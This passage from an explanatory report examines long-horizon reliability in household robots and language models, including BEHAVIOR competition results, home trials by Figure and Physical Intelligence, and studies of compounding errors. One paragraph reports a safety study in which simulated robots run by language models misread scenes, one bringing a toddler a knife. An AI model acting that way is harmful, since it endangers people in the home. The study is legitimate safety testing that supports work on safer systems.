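Sharper camera images raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, the largest improvement over a setting that already worked. Averaging overlapping predictions, as Zhao and colleagues had done with ACT, gave 0%, while carrying out each chunk in full gave 25%. Predicting positions relative to the robot's current posture also gave 0%, although the winning team used relative joint positions. Results on one task with one set-up therefore do not reliably predict what works elsewhere.

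### A simulated result reported as real homes

ZDNet Korea (2026) reported in April, citing *Forbes*, that robots safely complete only about 12% of tasks in real homes. The article gave Stanford's 2026 AI Index as the original source. It also said that the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K had a success rate of about 25% and a lower rate of full completion.

These figures closely match the 2025 winner's two scores, 12.4% full success and a Q-score of 0.26, so the 12% is probably the competition result, which involved no real homes. The article also contrasted the 12% with an 89.4% success rate in controlled simulations. If the 12% comes from BEHAVIOR, both figures describe simulated tasks, and the difference between them does not measure how much performance falls in the real world.

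### The 2026 competition

By the end of 2026, the 12% figure was also out of date. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and supplied 20,000 demonstrations, still 200 per task. It scheduled the announcement of winners for 4 November. It cut the time limit from twice the length of the average demonstration to one and a half times, and banned teams from repeating trials and submitting the best result of each.

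The North Star won with 48.2% full success and a Q-score of 0.683, according to the official results reproduced by He and colleagues, who came second. A Huawei team of the same name came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%.

| | 2025 winner | 2026 runner-up | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Time limit, relative to demonstrations | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Full success | 12.4% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
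| Q-score | 0.260 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Conditions met in an average unsuccessful trial | 16% | 35% | 39% |

Scores also rose on the 50 tasks from 2025, so easier new tasks do not explain the rise. On those 50 tasks, the runner-up's system fully completed 38.1% of the public trials with less time than the 2025 winner, which completed 11.2%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% on the same tasks for the system that came fourth.

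The leaderboard lists the winner's method as hierarchical "RSI", which is usually short for recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps improve itself. The label alone does not show how much the hierarchy helped.

#### What changed in the runner-up's system

He and colleagues replaced the VLA with a world action model, which predicts the next few moments of video along with the robot's actions. They used a 16-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. They observed a substantial improvement over their early experiments with π0.5 but did not publish a matched comparison, so the new model's size and training may matter as much as its video predictions.

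The model received the current image and two earlier ones, spanning two seconds in total, and an estimate of the current stage of the task. Trained on all 100 tasks, it fully completed 21.3% of trials. The researchers then divided the tasks into 17 groups and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each group. They put tasks that start in the same room into different groups, so that no adapter had to use the first images to tell them apart. With the adapters, the model fully completed 26.9% of trials.

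They also trained adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, using examples of each action from many tasks. A separate network identified the next action and switched to the right adapter. For most of these actions, the training examples included the small movements just beforehand, such as turning towards a door, so the robot also practised getting into position.

When a system combines separate skills, the robot's position at the start of each one matters. He and colleagues cite work by Rui and colleagues (2026), in which a language-model agent ran π0.5 skills in sequence. The robot sometimes finished one skill in a state from which the next could not begin. For example, a robot might pick up a plate successfully but hold it at an angle that won't fit the rack.

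With the action adapters and the best settings for each task, the system reached 38.1%, and the final version averaged 40.9% on the public trials. The researchers did not test the action adapters separately from the other changes, so the adapters' contribution is unclear. The final version scored almost the same on the hidden trials, 41.2%, so tuning the settings on the public trials does not seem to have inflated the score.

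Calling the model more often helped slightly. The robot fully completed 35.9% of trials when it received a new chunk of actions after every 20 actions, and 33.5% when it received one after every 40, which took half as many calls.

#### Reliable on some tasks, erratic on others

Success varied greatly between tasks. In 30 trials of each task, the runner-up's system always picked up the trash and stored the honey, and it moved boxes to storage in 93% of trials. It turned on the radio in only 67%, attached a camera to a tripod in 7% and never fully cleaned a trumpet. The radio and camera tasks each appear to have only one goal condition, so moving several objects can be easier than making one precise movement.

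Results also varied between attempts at the same trial. When He and colleagues took the best result for every trial from all their evaluations, full success rose to 79.5%. They considered this a sign of the method's potential. But repeated attempts raise such a figure even if the system does not improve. With a 41% chance of success each time, three independent attempts would produce at least one success in about 79% of cases:

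1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79.

The simulator resets the house between attempts, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to notice that it had failed and continue from the mess it had made.

Speed was less of a problem. With its fastest method of timing movements, the system took 211 seconds on average for successful runs on 60 tasks. The human demonstrations took 313 seconds, though the people were steering a robot rather than using their own hands.

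### Language models at the controls

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a different kind of test, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which general-purpose language models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1. This humanoid robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Each task is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, averaging 71.0 points and fully completing the task in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

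Each model walked the robot to its destination every time and left the packages where they were. Most models could also usually play a whole tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

In the dishwasher task, the robot has to take one dish from a table and put it in the rack. This takes so few steps that long-term planning can hardly explain the failures. Playing a melody requires a longer sequence of actions in the right order, yet the models succeeded at it far more often. On these tasks, the type of contact with an object seems to matter more than the number of steps.

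However, GPT-6.2 Astra did move precisely in some tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor in all ten episodes, and it moved the beads of an abacus to the right sum every time. A rigid part with a fixed place may suit a programmed movement better than cloth, which changes shape when the hand touches it. The models may also have needed more than five episodes to learn how to grasp a dish.

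For comparison, the system of He and colleagues fully completed 26 of 30 trials of a BEHAVIOR task called "putting dishes away after cleaning". It had learned from 200 demonstrations of that task and many more of related tasks. The two tests use different robots, grippers and simulators, so the difference in their results does not directly measure the value of demonstrations. The completed trials do show that a learned system can handle dishes in simulation.

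#### What the control interface contributes

A language model's performance on household tasks depends heavily on the commands available to it. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT Astra a memory of where things were and a set of ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With these, the model used a G1 robot to tidy a real kitchen without any training for that kitchen. It had to choose the next skill and react if a skill failed, while existing software controlled the movements. A model that writes its own code for a grasp has to work out the movements that HomeBody's skills already handled.

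Prepared knowledge can also help. He and colleagues describe an experiment by SenseNova and others, *Has GPT-6-Astra achieved embodied intelligence?* (2026), in which the model controlled the BEHAVIOR robot using notes derived from demonstrations. It fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks, close to the runner-up's 41.2%, though with only one trial per task the result is quite uncertain. Preparation and execution together took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task. The runner-up's policy produced more than two responses per second even while serving 100 trials at once.

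Planning and movement skills don't help if the model misunderstands the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written version but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often such mistakes would happen in a home.

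## Robots in real homes

In the BEHAVIOR competition, robots worked in simulated houses they had seen during training, and software checked whether each chore was done. But in a real home, the rooms and objects are new to the robot, and it has only its own sensors to tell whether a towel is folded. Two companies, Physical Intelligence and Figure, have tried their robots in homes that were not in the training data, but they measure success differently.

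### Naming the next subtask

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced the VLA that both leading BEHAVIOR entries of 2025 later built on. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom" and the current camera images, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then follows that instruction by producing a chunk of 50 joint movements, enough for one second. It learned to choose subtasks by training on labelled images and on sessions in which a person talked the robot through a job step by step.

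Physical Intelligence put robots in unfamiliar homes and asked them to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the same kind of mobile robot. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other types of robot, fixed robot arms in many different homes, and pictures and text from the web. The company also trained versions of the model without some of these sources. The table shows the share of subtasks, such as putting an object in the right place, that each version completed.

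| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web pictures and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without the other robot types used for π0 | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped mainly with objects the robot had never handled, while the recordings from many homes helped everywhere, even though they came from a different kind of robot. The scores give partial credit, so they can be much higher than the share of jobs the robot finishes. For example, if a job involves five objects and the robot handles each correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the whole job in only 39% of attempts.

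In another experiment, the company varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had also trained on recordings from the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings no longer explained most of the failures on these chores. The model still made mistakes, both in choosing what to do next and in moving.

The full research paper on π0.5 also tested how much the written subtasks contributed. One version of the model was trained on the subtask labels but did not write out subtasks when it ran. It performed second best, behind the complete model. Writing out each subtask helped, but a good part of the benefit came from learning the stages of a chore during training. This fits the offline experiments with eight cubes, in which a two-level policy made the same recordings easier to learn from.

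π0.5 has no separate check on whether a subtask succeeded, but the next camera image often serves as one. If someone knocks the pillow out of the gripper, the model sees a pillow on the floor and can choose the same subtask again. This works only when the image shows what has happened so far, and a closed cupboard hides what the robot has put in it.

### Why more memory can make a robot worse

By March 2026, when it introduced the memory system MEM, Physical Intelligence thought that combining skills over a long job was replacing single skills as the main difficulty for robots. In one of its tests, a robot has to set out the supplies for a recipe. It has to take the lid off a pot, put the pot in the sink, fetch potatoes, milk and butter from the top shelf of the fridge, and find a masher in a particular drawer. Throughout, it must remember the whole request and keep track of its progress.

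The simplest memory would be a complete recording of the job so far, but even at one image per second, fifteen minutes of video from three cameras amounts to 2,700 images, too many to process before every movement. A long history can also harm a policy that learns by imitation, even when the computer can process it all. The policy may learn to rely on patterns in the history that predict the demonstrator's next action but aren't the reason for it, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

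Suppose a demonstration consists of ten subtasks of 30 seconds each, and the policy outputs the current subtask once a second. After the first decision, 299 remain, and the subtask changes at only nine of them. On the recordings, a policy that receives its previous answer as input can therefore be right 290 times, or 97% of the time, by repeating that answer. In use, the same policy would never move on from the first subtask.

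A policy without access to its previous answer can't take this shortcut, so it has to learn from the images when a subtask is over. Memory is useful only if it contains what the policy needs and little else. MEM limits it to recent images and the written summary. The model chooses what to put in the summary in the same step as it chooses the next subtask. A note that three bowls are in the cabinet is the same whether the robot needed three attempts or ten, so it resembles the notes from smooth demonstrations more closely than the plain list of past instructions did, which had confused the robot in earlier tests.

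### Turning a late result into a signal for each movement

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, learns from practice on the real robot which of its attempts went well, information that imitation and memory don't provide. Each attempt gets only one label, success or failure, at the end. To judge individual movements from these labels, the researchers trained a value function, like those in OpenAI Five and the offline methods, to predict how much longer the robot needs to finish successfully.

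In training, every moment of a successful attempt has a known answer, the time that was left. Failed attempts receive a large penalty, so situations that often lead to failure look as if they were very far from the end. Once the value function has learned from many attempts, it can judge a short stretch of movement by comparing the predictions before and after:

gain = predicted time before − predicted time after − time spent.

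Suppose a robot has 40 seconds of folding left. If it has 30 left after two more seconds of work, it has gained eight seconds, but if it drops the shirt in that time and now needs 55, it has lost 17. Training labels each stretch of work as good or bad based on the time gained or lost, and the policy learns to produce movements that match the label. In use, the policy is always given the label "good". When a person takes over to correct the robot, the correction is also labeled good for training.

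The value function provides something like a milestone reward at every moment, without anyone having to list the milestones. On the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. People still had to judge each result, and the robot needed practice on each task.

### One four-minute run

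Figure builds humanoid robots and trains its own models, called Helix. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a video the company released on 27 January 2026. In four minutes, without human intervention, the robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes in cabinets across the kitchen, reloaded the dishwasher and started it. It closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands were full.

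Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that three networks controlled the robot at different speeds.

| Network | What it does | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets goals such as carrying the bowls to the counter | Slow; no rate given |
| System 1 | Turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the whole body | 200 times per second |
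| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced while it moves to those targets | 1,000 times per second |

This task was 61 steps long if a step is one of the actions Figure counts, or 48,000 if it is one of the targets System 1 produces in four minutes. The 61 actions are a better guide to how many things had to go right, because a slightly wrong target does no lasting harm when the next one follows five thousandths of a second later. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* uses the larger kind of number when it describes another demonstration, in which two robots tidied a bedroom in two minutes, as thousands of consecutive correct decisions. At 200 decisions per second, it would be 24,000. If every one had to be right, the robots could make only about three errors per 100,000 decisions and still have an even chance of success.

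Figure did not publish a success rate for the dishwasher task, and one successful run is too little evidence to estimate it. If each of the 61 actions succeeds 99% of the time and none can be repeated, the whole run succeeds 54% of the time. At 95% per action, about one run in 23 would succeed, which is still often enough to record a successful run on video. According to Figure, the robot could also recover from some errors, so its individual actions may have been less reliable than this calculation suggests. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it would work, so the video doesn't show what it could do in another kitchen.

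### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026 with a much more informative test. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran 420 trials in them, 140 for each of three chores. It reported that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without pretraining on human behaviour. The results have not been independently peer-reviewed, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

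Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that the company fixed the scoring rules in advance and evaluated the two models blind. A trial counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the whole task or if a person stepped in for safety. A towel was properly folded if its four corners met to within an inch. The robot had three minutes for each towel and one minute for each toy, each pillow and each side of the duvet.

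The robot had not trained in these homes or on the toys, towels and bedding used there, but it had trained on the three chores elsewhere. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, stresses that the robot used a separately trained version of the model for each chore, and gives the number of successes for each. From these counts we can estimate how reliably the robot handled each item, if we assume that its successes on different items are independent and that tidying a room means handling 14 toys.

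| Chore | Items that must all succeed | Whole task, without pretraining | Whole task, with pretraining | Estimated success per item, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 2 pillows, 2 duvet corners | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% → 91% |
| Folding towels | 4 towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% → 89% |
| Tidying toys | 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% → 94% |

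Tidying the toys had the lowest success rate, although by this estimate a toy was the easiest single item. The robot failed more often because it had to handle about 14 of them correctly. With only four toys and the same reliability per toy, it would have cleared the room 77% of the time. Here the number of items alone accounts for a good part of the difference between tasks, though failures probably clustered in difficult rooms, and the true figures per item may be lower.

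The same arithmetic makes the effect of pretraining look larger. The success rate on toys rose eightfold, while the estimated failure rate per toy fell by a factor of three, from 19% to 6%. That is still a large improvement, and far too large to be chance. (In its text Figure gives the overall rate without pretraining as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420, or 8.3%.)

The experiment shows that pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour, is much better than no pretraining, but it doesn't show whether Index is better than web data or recordings from other robots. The comparison model started from random values and saw only the data for its chore, whereas most current robot models start from a network trained on images and text.

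#### Does a 56% success rate count as generalisation?

*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, reports two competitors' objections to the results. Tony Zhao, who led the work on ACT and now runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, objected that the robot fails nearly half the time, and that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, went further, arguing that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so the figures prove that imitation learning does not generalise.

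Ensslen's definition combines two abilities that can fail separately. Comparing a robot's success in unfamiliar homes with its success in familiar ones would help tell them apart. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5, in homes it had never seen, did at least as well at the same chore as an earlier Helix 02 policy trained with data from the place where Figure tested it, and needed half as much task data. The models differ in other ways too, but the result agrees with Physical Intelligence's experiment with 100 homes. In both cases the robot did nearly as well in new places as in familiar ones but still failed often, so Zhao's complaint about reliability is the better founded of the two.

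Sunday Robotics reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes. 极客公园 notes that each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At Sunday's rate, its robot would fold four garments in a row successfully about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The tests also differed in their objects and rules, so this is only a rough comparison.

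The homes may also have been easier than lived-in ones. Figure chose the toys and bedding, and its staff scattered them before each trial. The journalist at 极客公园 thought the rented homes still looked a lot like 30 well-lit show flats.

### From a video to a product

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes what a robot has done once from what it does reliably and what customers already use it for. It grades tasks in five stages, from early research to production deployment. These are its grades for six household tasks.

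| Task | Grade in February 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in the lab | Accurate pouring, and evidence with new plants |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | One robot that can do the dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
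| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Success at the first attempt |

None of the six had reached even a pilot deployment as the authors defined the task. By contrast, commercial warehouse robots already picked up goods of many shapes and weights. Companies can arrange a warehouse around the robot, and when Amazon's Vulcan robot can't handle an item, it calls a person.

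Some of the most impressive endurance records come from robots repeating a short task many times. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4%. A badly folded napkin does not affect the next one, so each failure spoiled only one napkin. If every fold had depended on the one before, the robot would have had less than a 1% chance of completing the series. Figure's 200-hour logistics run probably also consisted of mostly independent tasks, since sorting one parcel rarely affects the next.

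Later results from 2026 filled some of the gaps in the table. In March, the kitchen job in the MEM tests covered dishes, storage and surfaces, though the robot did not use a dishwasher. In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no evidence that Figure's robot could tidy outside a controlled setting, and the results from the 30 homes later provided some. But Rivière and Denain also estimated that a robot priced at around $20,000 would need to be more than 90% reliable at laundry and cleaning to open up a large market. To clear a room of 14 toys 90% of the time, a robot would have to fail on fewer than one toy in 130, whereas Helix 2.5 failed on about one in 16, by the estimate above.

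#### Remote operators

A home robot can go on sale before it reaches that level if a person helps it. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the company 1X was taking pre-orders for its humanoid NEO in autumn 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned to start US deliveries that year. The company says NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy". For unfamiliar or complicated jobs, owners can book a remote expert to supervise it.

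A remote operator can keep errors from accumulating, much as a check after each stage does. A robot that fails on 6% of toys would need help about once per room, and with that help every room could end up tidy. The operator also supplies judgement the robot lacks, by noticing when something has gone wrong. But the buyer has to accept that a stranger may see inside the home, and the company has to pay someone each time the robot needs help.

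For the same reason, the number of robots in use does not show how well they work alone. By early 2026, Loki Robotics had run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for six months, in eight-hour shifts, and said that people had to take control remotely in many unusual cases. We will learn little about NEO's autonomy from its sales figures unless 1X also publishes how often its operators step in.

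### Moravec's paradox

Software can write a compiler, yet robots struggle to fill a dishwasher. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, while a one-year-old's perception and movement remained out of reach. His explanation was that animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they involve a great deal of hidden processing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

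The pattern has held up only in part. Walking is an ancient skill, yet every language model in Artificial Analysis's test walked its simulated robot to the destination. Rivière and Denain found that navigation was the most mature of the abilities they studied, with robots delivering food in several cities and inspecting pipes under water. They attribute this to navigation's tolerance for error. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course without consequence, but if it reaches for a glass with the same error, it will miss. So the harder physical tasks are those that involve contact and precision, which a simple contrast between moving and thinking would not predict.

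Moravec's explanation also doesn't directly cover task length. A baby's grasp takes a second or two, while a mathematical proof may need hundreds of dependent steps. If the paradox fully explained the difficulty, a short task with difficult contact would be harder for robots than a long one with easy contact.

#### Dexterity and touch

Evidence from very short tasks supports this. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on difficult manipulation challenges, including turning a key in a lock without any sense of force. Google DeepMind's robot, after training on thousands of demonstrations, laced a shoe in 70% of trials in an easy set-up and 40% in a messy one. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Each of these tasks involves one or two objects, so the robot has little to plan or remember.

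Better hands may help. Figure's newer robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Figure filmed it taking a single pill from a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. As with the dishwasher, the company gave no success rates, and it did not publish a comparison with the sensors switched off. Precision is also easier in factories, where everything stays in place. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs.

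#### The missing data

Many robotics companies think that the main obstacle is a lack of data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the movements of ordinary housework on a similar scale. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalisation "a Data Problem". The company collects recordings of everyday human behaviour through a phone app. According to 极客公园, it receives about 35 minutes of recordings per second. That would be some 50,000 hours a day, or 125 times the mobile-robot data used to train π0.5.

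Human recordings can be enough to teach a robot to navigate. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a model that learned from videos people had filmed at home, with no robot demonstrations, to walk to a place named in an instruction. The model still needed separate data for making beds and for folding towels.

Figure also claims that the benefit of more data is predictable. It trained four models on increasingly large parts of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. Their error in predicting actions on held-out data fell with each doubling of the training data. A forecast from the smaller runs missed the largest model's result by 0.54% of the total change. But this error measures only how closely predictions match recorded actions. Simchowitz and colleagues had shown in a simulation that such an error can fall while the policy gets worse in use. To support the data argument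 fully, Figure would have to show that whole-task success also rises with each doubling.

How much data a robot needs depends partly on the length of the task. A towel looks and feels much the same throughout a long chore, so a robot can learn to handle it from short recordings. But as the chore goes on, objects move and mistakes build up, which increases the number of situations the robot could face. Even fifty thousand hours of people doing housework well may show little of what a robot should do after dropping a duvet behind the bed.

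#### The cost of practice

Robots could learn such recoveries by practising, as π*0.6 did, but the time each attempt takes grows in proportion to the length of the task. A robot can attempt a four-minute chore at most 360 times a day and a fifteen-minute one 96 times, and each attempt is judged only once, at the end. Someone then has to crumple the towels or scatter the toys again. Figure says it has built more than 350 robots of its current model. If all of them practised around the clock, they would gain about a year of experience every day, compared with OpenAI Five's 180 years a day.

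Simulation avoids much of this cost for balance and walking. Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, then transferred it directly to real robots. It is harder to simulate exactly how a wet plate slips or a duvet catches on a bedpost, and the rest of a long chore may depend on what happens then.

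## Running sums and the Towers of Hanoi: long execution with the plan given

A home robot can fail because it sees badly, plans badly or moves clumsily, so it is hard to tell how much the length of the task contributes. Researchers can test the effect of length more cleanly with a language model, by giving it the whole plan and every fact it needs so that it only has to carry out one easy step after another. They have done this with running sums and with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

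### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, they sent one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to the running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57.

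The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

If the model's accuracy stayed constant at p per step, its chance of completing n steps without error would be p^n. Setting this equal to the success rate s gives n = ln(s) / ln(p). When p is close to 1, ln(p) is nearly −(1 − p), so the horizon for an even chance of success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, or 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A horizon of 15 steps corresponds to a constant accuracy of only 95.5%. Since the model was nearly perfect on the first turn, its accuracy must have fallen afterwards.

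The researchers also measured this fall directly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still declined as the conversation went on. Models rarely failed, even over many turns, when they only had to look up a word or add two numbers. They began to fail when they had to keep a running total, and failed more when they also had to look up the numbers.

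Larger models kept going for considerably longer. Knowing more facts could not explain this, because the dictionary already contained all the information the task required.

### Errors that lead to more errors

As a conversation continues, it gets longer and contains more mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

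When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But the models, including the largest, made more new errors when the researchers put more errors into the history. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had found a hint of this effect. Models predicted the last digit of an answer better when they were given the correct earlier digits than when they continued from their own.

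*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for such an effect. If q is the failure rate with a clean history, and each earlier error adds c to the failure rate of every later step, then the failure rate at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q = 1% and c = 2%, the error rate per step rises to 7.1% by step 100, and the model makes about three errors in 100 steps instead of one. These values are illustrative, since the paper did not fit the formula to data.

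Self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs are rare, because the history contains no mistakes until the model makes its first one. The chance of a perfect run therefore depends only on how accurate the model is with a clean history. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a single mistake isn't fatal, because it makes the system less likely to limit the damage. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in 20% to 48% of the labelled failures from three more realistic tests of agents, though they warn that judging which steps are wrong is partly subjective.

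Removing older turns from the conversation helped. This was safe because the latest total already accounts for the earlier turns. Asking the model to check its total at every turn helped much less. The checks filled up the available context, and models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Thinking before answering

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also be because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

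Thinking also increased the number of steps a model could manage in one turn. The researchers gave each model a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list for which it gave the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The last column below converts the results for thinking models into an error rate, assuming errors are independent.

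| Model | Steps in one turn | Errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

These models are from 2025, but *ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) found that newer ones also did worse on longer sequences. It tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event leads to the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. Astra's scores fell least when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. But a scene with more stages is also harder to design, so the test does not isolate execution as the running sum does.

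In a closer comparison, Pai and Xian (2026, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The calculation takes 64 rounds and 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call and put them in the right order. It produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer. Another 71 sessions ended without an answer because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned a trial run. Its true success rate was therefore between 20%, if all 71 sessions count as failures, and 62%, if they are excluded.

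In seven of the long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which suggests that the mistakes were not independent. The model had no written counter of the rounds in these runs. In the separate tests in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote out stayed correct.

Pai and Xian also found that the model succeeded only if the software kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns. This seems to contradict the running-sum results, where thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning. The results probably differ because each answer in the running sum contains everything the next turn needs, while the model computing MD5 also had to keep track of its place in the procedure.

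### Do errors have to compound?

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from those before it. LeCun argued in 2023 that such models are doomed, applying the formula p^n to tokens. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. Better training can lower e, but on this argument the probability still falls exponentially with n.

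The running-sum results are worse than LeCun assumed in one respect, because accuracy per step fell instead of staying constant. But GPT-5's result shows that e can be extremely small. Even if each of its 2,176 additions had taken only one token, a 1% risk of error per token would have given it about a one in three billion chance of getting the right sum.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the risk is also uneven, because only a few tokens decide whether an answer is right. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1% risk and the others carry almost none, the answer is right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 carried that risk, it would be right 0.004% of the time. This unevenness helps much less with an exact calculation, where every step counts, than with an essay, where many wordings will do.

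Recovery makes a larger difference. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proves a form of the compounding argument in which a wrong intermediate result has some chance of leading back to a right one. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the greatest chance of recovery, success on very long tasks tends to at most

c / (c + ε).

The limit is zero without recovery, as LeCun argued, but 91% with ε = 1% and a recovery rate of 10%.

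The evidence on how often models recover from errors is mixed. When Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model to do the arithmetic, the copy often noticed mid-reasoning that a result was too large and corrected it. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. LeCun's argument therefore holds for a system that never corrects itself and that nobody checks, but an autoregressive system is not necessarily like that.

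### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

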